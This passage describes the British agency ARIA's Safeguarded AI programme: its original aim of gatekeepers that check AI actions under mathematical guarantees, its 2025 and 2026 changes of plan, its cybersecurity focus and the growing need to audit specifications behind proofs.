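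The largest programme based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA launched in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that training special ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile.

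In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from that work to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is now focusing first on cybersecurity, where an earlier American military programme provides a precedent. Its conventional software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Energy grids, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

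AI is likely to make proofs much easier to produce, as Vibecheck's second place suggests. Ammann expects people will then have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions, because a proof is only as trustworthy as the ones it relies on.
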